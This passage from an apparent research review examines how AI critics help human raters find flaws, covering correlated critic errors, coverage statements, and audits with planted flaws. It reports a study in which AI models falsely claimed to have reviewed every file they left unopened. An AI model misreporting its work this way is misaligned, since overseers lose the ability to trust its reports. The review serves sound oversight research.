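A coverage statement addresses omissions more directly, because it separates passages the critic checked and found sound from those it never checked. Its effect would depend on where the missed flaws are. In the earlier hypothetical, the critic misses four of ten flaws, and raters who see the critique find 20% of the missed flaws. Suppose a coverage statement raises that rate to 50% in passages marked as unchecked but lowers it to 10% in checked passages, which raters now have an explicit reason to skip.

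If three of the four missed flaws are in unchecked passages, *u* doubles to 0.4. If only one is, *u* stays at 0.2, and if none are, it falls to 0.1. A coverage statement is therefore most useful when the critic misses flaws because it didn't check the passages containing them, and it can do harm when the critic checked those passages but failed to recognise the flaws.

Critics can also overlook whole types of problem. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of the files that tell AI coding agents how to work on a project. Formatting made up 19.0% of AI reviewers' comments and 2.8% of humans', while completeness made up 5.4% of AI reviewers' comments and 24.6% of humans'. When three AI reviewers examined changes on which people had raised 1,912 concerns, they reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of them. The scoring was strict, and a second human would probably not have raised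 all the same concerns either. Even so, telling raters that the critic commented often on formatting and rarely on completeness would have helped them decide where to concentrate.

AI reviewers can also skip part of the material. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of published papers and noted three cases in which the AI had missed something in the supplementary material. A note that the critic had read only the main text would have warned them.

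Such a statement has to be true, but AI models often misreport what they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. They instructed each model to report how it had scoped its review, then compared these reports with logs of what the model had opened. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had appeared in the model's input.

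In 774 of 1,140 runs, the models left at least one file unopened, although all the files would have fitted in their input. In 53% of these incomplete runs, the model wrote that it had reviewed everything, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap. Even Claude Opus 5, which had the best record, disclosed the gap in only 25 of its 61 incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 3 of 78. Another AI model judged whether the reports were misleading, so these shares depend partly on its judgment.

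Models that falsely claimed full coverage also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as models that had opened every file. A rater who trusted the claim would have little reason to look for missed defects, even though these reviews missed more of them. Models that opened every file still missed some defects, so even an honest report of full coverage would not guarantee that the review had found them all.

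Software could write the coverage statement from the log instead of relying on the model's own account. For a project with many files, it could list those that the critic never opened. The log is less informative for a single chatbot reply, because the critic receives the whole reply at once and the log can't show which claims it considered. One solution could build on Jain and colleagues' assistant, which had to list each claim and cite evidence for it, while software checked that the quotations matched the search results. The same software could mark any part of a reply that no listed claim covered.

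None of these studies measured which flaws raters found after seeing a coverage statement, and apparently no other published experiment has either. Smyth and colleagues tested whether models' statements were true, not how people responded to them. A direct test would plant flaws in both the passages the statement lists as checked and those it lists as unchecked. Otherwise, the test could show that raters search the unchecked passages better but miss that they search the checked ones worse.

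## Do several different critics cover what one misses?

A second critic might comment on passages the first one never checked. In the *Titanic* example, it could correct "second voyage", so the rater would only have to confirm the correction rather than find the error alone.

Adding a critic can reduce the number of flaws that no critique mentions. But there is little reason to expect raters to search harder for the flaws that remain. They may search less carefully, because they may trust unmarked text more when two critics have reviewed it.

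Suppose two critics each miss 40% of the flaws. If their misses are independent, they jointly miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they miss exactly the same flaws, they jointly miss 40%, and the second critic adds nothing. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation *ρ* between their misses:

joint misses = 0.16 + 0.24 × *ρ*.

The joint share could even fall below 16% if each critic tended to catch the flaws the other missed. The table applies the formula to the earlier hypothetical output with 10 flaws, keeping *a* at 0.9.

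| Two critics that each miss 4 of 10 flaws | Flaws that neither flags | Total found if *u* stays at 0.2 | Total found if *u* falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses (*ρ* = 0) | 1.6 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Partly shared misses (*ρ* = 0.5) | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Identical misses (*ρ* = 1) | 4.0 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

With one critique, raters find 6.2 flaws, or 7.4 if a safeguard fully restores their own search. Adding a second, independent critic would help more than that safeguard, even if raters searched no better than they do with one critique. But if the second critic missed the same flaws as the first and made raters search less, they would find fewer flaws.

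Even critics that have nothing in common are unlikely to be fully independent, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose two critics each miss 10% of the easy flaws and 70% of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of both. Each critic misses 40% overall. If their misses are otherwise independent, both critics miss 1% of the easy flaws and 49% of the hard ones. That is 25% of all flaws, compared with 16% if they were fully independent.

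### How similar AI models' mistakes are

AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can mislead people as well as models.

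When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even after adjustment for such factors. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure of similarity. So using critics from two companies doesn't guarantee that they'll make different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

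These figures describe which wrong answer two models choose, not how often both are wrong, so they can't be used in the formula for joint misses. They are more relevant to false flags. Two critics could both wrongly claim that the *Titanic* sank on 14 April, and a rater might take their agreement as confirmation.

Critics can also share mistakes with the model that wrote the answer. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, because any wrong answer that matched the marking model's own was counted as correct. The effect was stronger for models from the same company as the marking model. Even a single critic may therefore catch more mistakes if it comes from a different company than the model that wrote the answer.

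A team also has to decide how to combine the critics' comments. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, though with 15 attempts some of those answers could be lucky guesses. A majority vote got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%, because models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

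If a team shows raters only the comments that most critics make, raters won't see the flaws that only one critic noticed. Showing every comment reveals those flaws but also passes on every critic's false flags. Raters then have to tell the real flaws from the false ones, which is reasonable if checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

### What several reviewers find together

Three studies of AI reviewers give more direct evidence on whether different critics miss the same flaws, though they compare AI comments with human comments rather than with a complete list of flaws.

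*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* reports the most discouraging result. Its three coding agents together found 6.9% of the concerns human reviewers raised about instruction files, compared with 3.9% for the best single agent. On 347 of the 446 changes, they raised none of the reviewers' concerns. The agents also shared blind spots, finding none of the 38 concerns about invented content and only one of the 146 about rules with no practical value.

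The missed concerns weren't trivial. Where the outcome was recorded, the developers who wrote the changes acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed and 55% of those that at least one agent found. The researchers had counted such action as a sign that a concern was valid, which raises both figures.

Codex and Claude Code, which run on models from different companies, also raised the same false alarm. Both told a developer to update a file because Java 25 was the latest long-term-support version, but the human reviewer had confirmed that the file was right to name Java 21.

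AI reviewers do better on ordinary code. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) gives a tool's review to a coding agent, which revises the code, and then runs a test based on what a human reviewer asked for. According to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, single tools passed 20% to 32% of these tests, and four tools together passed 41.5%. The method can undercount, because a review may suggest a reasonable fix that the test doesn't accept.

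In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed 82 scientific papers that human referees had also reviewed. One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the criticisms that the human referees made, and the three together raised 46.3%. For criticisms that scientists judged correct, significant and well supported, the shares were 36.3% and 59.2%.

The table compares these results with the coverage that independent reviewers would reach, calculated from the rates for single reviewers.

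| Material reviewed | One AI reviewer | All together | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files, three agents | 1.3% to 3.9% | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Code, four tools | 20% to 32% | 41.5% | 65% to 75% |
| Scientific papers, three models | 26.9% | 46.3% | 61% |

Adding critics increased coverage in all three cases, but by less than if the critics had found concerns independently. The gap is smallest for instruction files only because the agents found so few concerns there. Those concerns coincided about eight times as often as expected by chance, but there were too few of them for the overlap to lower total coverage much.

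AI reviewers of the scientific papers made the same criticisms as each other more often than human referees did. A comment from one AI review and a comment from another AI review of the same paper made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two human reviews. The AI reviews were about half as long, which by itself could roughly double the rate, but the AI rate was about seven times the human rate.

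For 83.0% of the human criticisms, the three AI reviewers commented on the same part of the paper, but they made the same criticism only 46.3% of the time. A rater who reads an AI comment on the right passage might notice a different flaw there. The study didn't test this, but the developers Tufano and colleagues studied tended to look near the places GPT-4 had commented on.

A person may add more variety than another AI. One AI reviewer covered 27.1% of a referee's criticisms, about as many as a second human referee did (25.8%). About a quarter of the AI reviewers' comments had no human counterpart, and scientists judged 82% of those correct. AI reviewers therefore resemble each other more than they resemble people, which is a reason to preserve the rater's own search, for example by having raters lock a list of the problems they found before they see any critique.

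### Different models, instructions or passages

A team can vary its critics by using different models, giving one model different instructions, or assigning each critic a different part of the output. The results above suggest that using different models helps somewhat. Instructions are easier to change than models. One critic could look for factual errors, another for missing information, and a third for security problems.

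The limited evidence on giving critics different instructions is discouraging. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo review code on which human reviewers had made 447 useful comments. It matched 45 of them (10%), or 23% counting cases where it noticed the same type of problem but was vague or suggested another fix. The researchers then picked three types of problem that the model had never caught, such as poorly named methods and wrong conditions. When they asked it to check each change for the relevant type, it answered "ok" every time.

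GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, and a current model might respond better to such a prompt. But Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which different prompts and sampling settings also did not restore variety to a single model's output. Telling a model where or how to look won't help if it can't recognise the flaw. Instructions are more promising when a critic can recognise a type of problem but seldom mentions it.

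Assigning critics different passages means that no passage gets a second reading. If two critics each review half of an answer and miss 40% of the flaws in their half, together they still miss 40%. The split helps only if critics miss fewer flaws when they have less to read. If each missed 30% instead, together they would miss 30%, compared with 16% for two independent critics that each miss 40% but both read the whole answer.

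Critics may do better with less to read. Models in the study by Smyth and colleagues often left files unopened, and assigning every file to a critic would make this less likely. When Crupi and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo more context, including the other changed files and the files they depended on, the share of human comments it matched fell from 10% to 4%, and the share of changes in which it reported no problem rose from 4% to 56%. The test with more context left out 24 changes that were too large, so the two sets of changes were not identical.

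A critic that sees only one passage can't catch a contradiction between two passages. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers already struggled with bugs that depend on code elsewhere in the project. A team could have one critic read the whole output while others each read one part. Apparently no published experiment has tested, on the same outputs, whether it helps most to vary the critics' models, their instructions or the passages they read.

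### When neither critic comments

When two critics find nothing wrong with an answer, a rater should be less reassured if both tend to miss the same errors. Suppose again that one answer in five contains a serious error and that critics never raise false alarms. If a critic that misses 40% of such errors reports nothing, the chance of an error falls from 20% to 9.1%. If a second, equally good critic also reports nothing, the chance falls further to 3.8% if its misses are independent of the first critic's, but stays at 9.1% if it misses exactly the same errors.

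A rater who assumes the critics are independent would therefore underestimate the risk by more than half. Seeing two company names on the screen may encourage this mistake by suggesting two separate opinions. A team could instead measure how often both critics miss a known flaw and show raters that figure.

No experiment seems to have measured *u* while varying the number of AI critics, so the possible fall from 0.2 to 0.1 in the first table is an assumption. A test would again need unaided raters' results on the same flaws, because flaws that two critics both miss are probably harder to find than flaws that a single critic misses.

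### Longer lists

More critics also mean more comments to read. In Crupi and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo made about seven comments per review. The researchers examined a sample of those that matched no human comment. Of the ones they felt able to judge, 43% raised a meaningful problem, 25% did not, and 32% were generic, such as a suggestion to double-check the change. Three such critics would give a rater about 20 comments, many useless or repeated. Scientists who assessed the AI reviews of papers complained about repetition between AI reviewers in 28 of their 260 comments on weaknesses.

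If raters start skimming long lists of critiques, a second critic helps less. In the case with partly shared misses, raters find 7.0 flaws with two critics if *a* stays at 0.9, compared with 6.2 with one critic. If *a* falls below about 0.78 with two critics, they find fewer than 6.2. None of these studies measured whether *a* falls as a list grows. Saunders and colleagues showed raters up to eight comments at once, but did not vary the number to test for overload.

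A team may get some of the same benefit by letting its existing critic write more. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes a tool that originally made at most five comments per paper. When the researchers raised the limit to 15, the version running on GPT-5.4 wrote 7.4 comments on average, up from 3.6, and covered 42% of the strongest human criticisms, up from 27%. The quality of its comments did not fall. The gain in coverage was about 16 points, compared with 23 from adding two more AI reviewers, although the two tests used somewhat different sets of papers and scoring methods.

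A longer review is not necessarily a better one, however. Another reviewing tool in the same test wrote nearly 19 comments per paper and covered 41% of the criticisms, but only 58% of its comments were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 95% for the GPT-5.4 tool.

### Second opinions on a single answer

Research on second opinions shows how people respond when two advisers disagree. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which crowdworkers judged whether a film review was positive or negative. An AI suggested an answer, and some participants also saw a second opinion.

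In the first experiment, with 428 people, a second opinion on every review made participants less likely to follow the AI, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Both effects were larger when the second opinion disagreed with the AI more often. Accuracy didn't change significantly, but participants took longer and felt more confident in their correct answers. A second experiment, with 516 people, had similar results whether the label attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI.

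For critiques, this would mean a higher *r* and a lower *a*. Lu and colleagues think the benefit was limited because second opinions often disagreed with the AI when it was right. In a third experiment with 336 people, some could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong AI answers without rejecting more correct ones, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. Because they chose to ask, they may have differed from the comparison group in other ways.

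With critiques, disagreement is often less explicit, because one critic comments on a passage and the other doesn't. If raters treat the missing comment as evidence that the flaw isn't real, they will dismiss the comments that justify having a second critic. Suppose two independent critics each flag 6 of 10 flaws. On average, both flag 3.6 of them and only one flags another 4.8. If raters accept 95% of the shared comments but only 60% of the others, they find 6.3 flaws, compared with about 8.0 if they accepted 95% of both kinds.

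Merging the comments into one list, without showing how many critics made each, would remove this reason to dismiss them. But it would hide agreement between critics, and that agreement can help raters recognise false flags when critics don't make the same mistakes.

### Arguments for both answers

An interface can also present disagreement by having one model argue both sides. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this on 192 online participants. Each answered four hard two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone, then questioned a chatbot running GPT-3.5 and could revise their answer. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. When the researchers asked it beforehand, the model had answered exactly three of each participant's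 four questions correctly.

Half of the participants also read machine-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. Overall, accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so people would have done better by always accepting its original answer.

| | Read both arguments | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 73% | 69% |
| Increase in the odds given to the model's answer | about 2.9 times | about 5 times |
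| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

The 4-point difference in accuracy could be due to chance. When the model's original answer was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. They found no matching drop in accuracy when the model was right. Jain and colleagues' raters, who saw two opposing write-ups, did no better than unaided raters.

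The arguments made participants' stated probabilities less accurate (a higher Brier score). Participants who hadn't read the arguments were more confident in the model's answers, which improved their scores because the model was usually right. The result might reverse with a model that is wrong more often.

Some participants did more than choose between two arguments. In 72 cases, a participant answered correctly although the model's original answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, the participant exposed contradictions by questioning the model, combined information from different replies, or both. In another 20, the model supported the correct answer this time. Contradictions may therefore prompt people to investigate, but these participants had already been given the question to investigate. They also would not find contradictions if the model were consistently wrong.

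### Research that increases confidence in wrong answers

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to outside sources. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and its reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written, which they could research to check its answer.

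The list, which is similar to a second critic that runs on the same model with different instructions, did not help. Participants with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. The probability that participants with the list assigned to the correct answer also rose slightly less from start to end. In the first of two waves, participants with the list did significantly worse, but in the second, which had different instructions and pay, they did not.

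For the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought at least one item on the list would probably point a non-expert towards the right answer, but that often fewer than half would. Participants may have followed other items or not realised that what they found was important.

In both groups, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Research can thus strengthen a false belief if people look mainly for confirmation or can't understand the sources. The same could happen to a rater who looks up a critic's comment, and a second critic making the same false claim might add to the effect.

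Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more messages with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. If so, the person is a useful second critic only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

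In *Confirmation Bias*, the conference version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) caution that the lack of benefit applies only to the simple methods and settings they tested. Their participants chose between two stated answers, so the experiments did not measure how people search for flaws that no critic has flagged, or the effect of critics built on different models.

### What disagreement can reveal about missed flaws

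When critics disagree about a comment, the rater knows which passage to check. If two critics disagree about the *Titanic*'s destination, for example, the rater has to look up the route but has no reason to check the voyage number unless the source happens to mention it.

The overlap between two critiques could be more useful, because it can help estimate how many flaws both critics missed. The method comes from counting wildlife, where researchers mark some animals and see how many of them turn up in a second catch. If two critics each flag 6 real flaws and share *k* of them, the estimated total is 6 × 6 ÷ *k*. An overlap of 3 would suggest 12 flaws in all, of which the critics have flagged 9, so the rater should look for three more.

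The estimate is only valid if the critics' misses are independent. In the earlier example with partly shared misses, both critics flag 4.8 of the same flaws, and together they flag 7.2. The formula gives a total of 7.5, which suggests that about 0.3 flaws remain, when the true number is 2.8. Two similar AI critics would therefore produce a falsely reassuring estimate. Replacing one of them with a list that the rater writes before seeing the critique would probably work better, since people and AI reviewers seem to overlap less in the flaws they find.

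## Can planted flaws and critique-free samples keep raters searching?

Comparing two lists of flaws can't reveal flaws missing from both. A team can plant some flaws or check a sample of the raters' work to find out whether raters still search for themselves. These audits can measure how far raters' attention has fallen. They can also help restore it, because raters who know that any answer may be a test have a reason to keep looking.

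An audit may measure how well raters search or encourage them to search, but not do both. If the team keeps its tests secret, it learns how well raters search but gives them no reason to search harder. If it announces the tests but runs only five a month, raters may stay alert, but the team will have too few results to tell.

### Three ways to run an audit

A seeded flaw, or seed, is a flaw that the team plants in an answer. In the simplest method, the team takes an ordinary answer and the critic's comments on it, then changes a correct detail that no comment mentions. In the *Titanic* reply, it could change Southampton to Liverpool, and the critique would still cover only the destination and the date of the sinking. A rater reviews the altered reply as usual, and the team checks whether the rater's list mentions Liverpool, then tells the rater the result.

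This method guarantees that the critique omits the flaw, but the critic might well have caught the Liverpool error if it had been run on the altered reply. The flaws that critics miss are probably harder to find. A more realistic method is to plant many flaws, run the critic on the altered answers, and use only the flaws it misses. This takes more work, because the team has to discard every planted flaw that the critic catches.

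Planted flaws also make the critic look worse than it is. If raters react by dismissing good comments, *a* falls, so the team has to track both *a* and *u*.

A critique-free sample is a random share of answers, perhaps one in 20, that raters judge without a critique, so it needs no invented flaws. To see how the critique affects *u*, the team can give each sampled answer to three raters, two without the critique and one with it. Suppose one unaided rater finds 60 real flaws that the critiques leave out. If the other unaided rater finds 30 of those 60 and the aided rater finds 15, the critique has cut the rate of finding them from 50% to 25%. Both rates are probably too high for unflagged flaws in general, because another rater had already found these 60, but the comparison is fair.

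Raters can see when the critique is missing, though, so they may search carefully on those answers and go back to relying on the critic for the other 19. Critique-free samples therefore give raters practice at searching, but no reason to look beyond a critique when they have one.

In expert re-rating, the team has an expert judge a random sample of the rated answers from scratch. The expert should see neither the critique nor the rater's list of flaws, since either could lead the expert to miss the same flaws. The team then compares the results, settles any disagreements, and counts the real flaws that both the critique and the rater left out. Raters can't tell which answers the expert will check, so this can encourage them to search every one. It also uses real flaws in unaltered text.

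Experts are expensive, and their judgments aren't a perfect answer key. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five collections of correct and flawed solutions, with expert notes on the errors. An extended version (2025) describes how the experts worked. Two medical reviewers checked 2,383 sentences from machine-written arguments about surgery. Both found a problem in 598 sentences, but in another 479 only one of them did. Clinicians also answered 319 difficult exam questions, with two clinicians per question, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. A team that treats every flaw an expert reports as real may therefore blame raters for missing flaws that a second expert would dispute.

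### Estimating how many flaws remain

A team can use planted flaws to estimate how many real flaws raters have missed. Suppose the team plants 20 flaws that the critiques leave out, and raters find 12 of them, or 60%. In the same answers, the raters find 18 real flaws that the critiques left out. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, those 18 are about 60% of the total. The answers then contain about 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30 real flaws that the critiques left out, and the raters have missed about 12 of them.

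With only 20 planted flaws, this estimate is very rough. Finding 12 of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%, which would put the total number of real flaws between 23 and 47. The estimate also assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. If raters find 60% of planted flaws but only 45% of real ones, the true total is 40.

The overlap method can also be applied to a rater's list and a critic's, without planting any flaws. Suppose a rater lists 12 real flaws before seeing the critique, the critic independently lists 15, and 9 flaws are on both lists. The rater found 9 of the critic's 15, or 60%. If the rater also found 60% of all the flaws, the total is 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. The two lists together contain 12 + 15 − 9 = 18 different flaws, so the rater and critic both missed about two.

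As with two critics, shared blind spots make the estimated total too low. If the answer contains 10 more flaws of a kind that neither the rater nor the critic ever notices, the formula still gives 20 when the true total is 30. Planted flaws can reveal such a blind spot, but only if the team thinks to include flaws of that kind.

False flags can instead make the estimate too high. If 3 of the critic's 15 comments were false and the rater had listed none of them, the formula should have used 12 instead of 15, which gives a total of 16. Someone has to verify both lists before the team relies on the result.

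### How many seeds it takes to notice a decline

Suppose raters found 60% of seeded flaws in one quarter and the team wants to know if that rate later falls to 50%. The usual formula for the number of seeds needed in each quarter is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, this works out at roughly 385 seeds per quarter. A fall to 40% would take only about 95, but a fall to 55% would take about 1,530.

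That figure assumes independent results. If each rater reviews 10 seeds and results from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the team needs 45% more, or about 560. Using more raters with fewer seeds each would reduce this increase.

If each answer has one seed and each review takes fifty minutes, the median time for McAleese and colleagues' contractors, even 385 seeds would take about 320 hours of rating each quarter. Planting several flaws in one answer would save time, but an answer with many more errors than usual might alert the rater.

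### Fake weapons in airport luggage

Airport security has long used planted targets. Many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-rays of passengers' bags. It typically does this to 1% to 4% of bags. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the software planted it. If so, the officer has to examine the bag again without the fake item. The European Union requires extra training for officers whose detection rate falls below a threshold.

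The practice is meant to measure officers' performance and to keep them searching. Real bombs are extremely rare in luggage, and people are less likely to detect targets that seldom appear. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Wolfe and colleagues from 2005 and 2007 among the evidence for this effect. Planted images make threats appear more often and give officers feedback they would otherwise almost never get.

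As critics improve, raters may face the same problem. Suppose one answer in five contains a serious flaw. A critic that catches half of these leaves an unflagged flaw in 10% of answers, while a critic that catches 90% leaves one in 2%. If rare flaws are harder to notice, raters would find a smaller share of the flaws that the better critic misses. Planting a flaw in another 3% of answers, close to the rate at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, would raise the share of answers with an unflagged flaw from 2% to about 5%.

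There is much less evidence that planted images keep officers searching. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) state that planting images improves detection, citing earlier work. But neither their experiment nor Buser and colleagues' analysis compares officers who see planted images with officers who don't.

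The evidence that planted images measure performance is stronger. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers over four years. They compared the officers' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their bags. Officers found the item in 79% of these tests. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, equivalent to finding about 85% of the items instead of 79%.

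However, officers found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. Planted images can therefore help identify the better officers, but the detection rate for them overstates how many real threats officers catch. If planted flaws were easier to find than real ones, a team would underestimate how many real flaws its raters had missed.

Judging individuals reliably takes many tests. About 100 planted images per officer gave scores with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual. Reaching that took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the period. A rater who spends fifty minutes on each answer and sees one seed in every 20 answers would need almost 1,700 hours, close to a full working year,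 to see 100 seeds. The airport's figures may not apply exactly to raters, since reliability depends on how much people differ. But for long reviews, it makes more sense to use seeds to monitor a whole team than to grade each rater.

Immediate feedback can also backfire. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the software indicates that it planted nothing. A rater who learned immediately that Liverpool was a test might stop before reaching "second voyage". A team can avoid this by giving feedback only after the rater has submitted the full list.

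### Raters who lose the critique

A critique-free sample is a useful baseline only if raters can still search for flaws on their own after working with critiques. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) reports some evidence on this. In the study, 32 raters, all with a degree in a climate-related field, judged short AI answers to questions about climate change. GPT-4 critiqued each answer on eight qualities, such as clarity, accuracy and completeness, and had to support its criticisms of the answer's content with quotations from Wikipedia.

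Bulian and colleagues compared three groups of raters judging GPT-4's own answers: some saw critiques, some had seen critiques in earlier studies but now worked without them, and a separate pool had never seen any. Raters with critiques reported the most issues, those who had used them before reported fewer, and those who had never seen them reported the fewest. Earlier help therefore did not seem to have left raters less able to search for issues. The researchers suggest that raters learn from repeated exposure to critiques.

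That result is encouraging, but it has other possible explanations. Raters who had seen critiques had also taken part in earlier studies, so they may have improved through practice alone. The researchers also had no answer key to check the extra issues against, and some may not have been real. For example, a rater who has read many complaints about missing detail may simply make that complaint more often. The comparison also doesn't show whether raters look beyond a critique while it is on the screen.

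Comparing the same raters with and without critiques could miss a long-term loss of skill. If years of help made raters worse at searching, they might do worse both with and without critiques, and the gap between the two conditions could stay the same. A team can check for this by keeping a separate group of raters who never see critiques, as Bulian and colleagues did.

Bulian and colleagues also wrote 30 questions and answers that each contained one known issue. At least two of the three raters assigned to an answer found the issue in 23 cases with critiques and 18 without. At least one rater found it in 28 cases with critiques and 25 without. The results don't separate issues the critique mentioned from issues it missed, so they can't be used to calculate *u*.

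A team has to decide beforehand what counts as finding a seed. In one of the 30 answers, Bulian and colleagues had planted a claim based on anecdotal evidence. Every rater gave the answer a low mark for accuracy but ticked "incorrect" as the reason instead of "anecdotal", and this was counted as a miss. A rule this strict can make raters look less attentive than they are. But if a team gives credit for any low score, a rater who noticed a different flaw, or guessed, would appear to have found the seed.

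### Letting raters see the critic fail

Planted flaws can also help train raters before they start work. A trainee reviews several answers whose critiques omit a serious flaw, lists the flaws in each answer, and then learns what the critic missed. Trainees discover for themselves that they have overlooked something, whereas Skitka's students received warnings, which had no detectable effect on omissions.

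Bulian and colleagues' training for new raters had some of these features. The raters worked through four answers, each with a known main issue, and could not continue until they had identified it. They then took an admission test on three realistic answers, gaining or losing points for issues they found, missed or wrongly reported. A version aimed at overreliance would add a critique that omits the main issue.

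People may also judge an AI's answers differently once they know it often fails. In *FindTheFlaws*, clinicians evaluated GPT-4's answers to the 319 exam questions, which the researchers had chosen so that the model got only about 20% right. The researchers told the clinicians this before the last 170 questions. One clinician, who worked on the whole set, agreed with GPT-4 on 69% of the earlier questions and 58% of the later ones, while their agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%.

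The other nine clinicians, who divided the questions among themselves, showed almost no change on either measure. The two parts of the set contained different questions, and the researchers did not randomly assign who received the warning, so the warning may not explain the first clinician's improvement. The clinicians learned of GPT-4's failures from a message rather than by making mistakes, so this is only indirect evidence about training with planted flaws.

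### Where to find realistic flaws

*FindTheFlaws* could supply ready-made seeds for some kinds of work. Its five collections cover several subjects, and their flaws have different origins.

| Collection | Subject | Origin of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | GPT-4's own mistakes on exam questions |
| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban | Mistakes by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when arguing for both answers to a question |
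| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, science and finance | Errors that GPT-4 inserted and the researchers checked |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Science | Deceptive solutions that GPT-4 drafted and experts mostly revised |
| Python650 | Programming | Bugs that GPT-4 inserted and then failed to notice |

Python650's method is particularly useful for measuring *u*. The researchers had GPT-4 insert a subtle bug into correct programs and ran tests to confirm that the altered programs failed. They then selected 325 programs in which GPT-4 missed the bug when asked to check the code. A critique by GPT-4 would probably have omitted these bugs, so nobody would have needed to delete a comment to create the omission.

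A newer critic would catch many of the flaws in these collections. The best model that Recchia and colleagues tested in 2026 could tell correct programs from flawed ones almost perfectly. A team would therefore have to run its own critic on the collections and keep only the flawed solutions it misses, which might be few. The best models identified the error in 80% of the flawed solutions in the medical collection, 69% in GPQA Diamond Plus and 87% in Modified TheoremQA. That leaves about 100 of the 446 flawed solutions, far fewer than the 385 needed to detect a ten-point fall in each quarter. The collections could still provide examples for training, or for a first test of whether raters search at all.

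A team that plants only flaws that lead to a wrong final answer may overestimate how well its raters search. Recchia and colleagues tested models on explanations that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the real problem in 40% of them and human experts in 26%, although the experts often disagreed about what the problem was.

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that introducing flaws is always somewhat artificial, and that the mix of errors may differ from what a deceptive model would produce. Flaws that models made on their own avoid part of this problem. Real flaws that experts found in earlier re-ratings would be closer still to what raters see at work, since they come from the same kinds of answers and the critic is known to have missed them. The team could reuse these with raters who haven't seen them.

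### Raters who learn to recognise the tests

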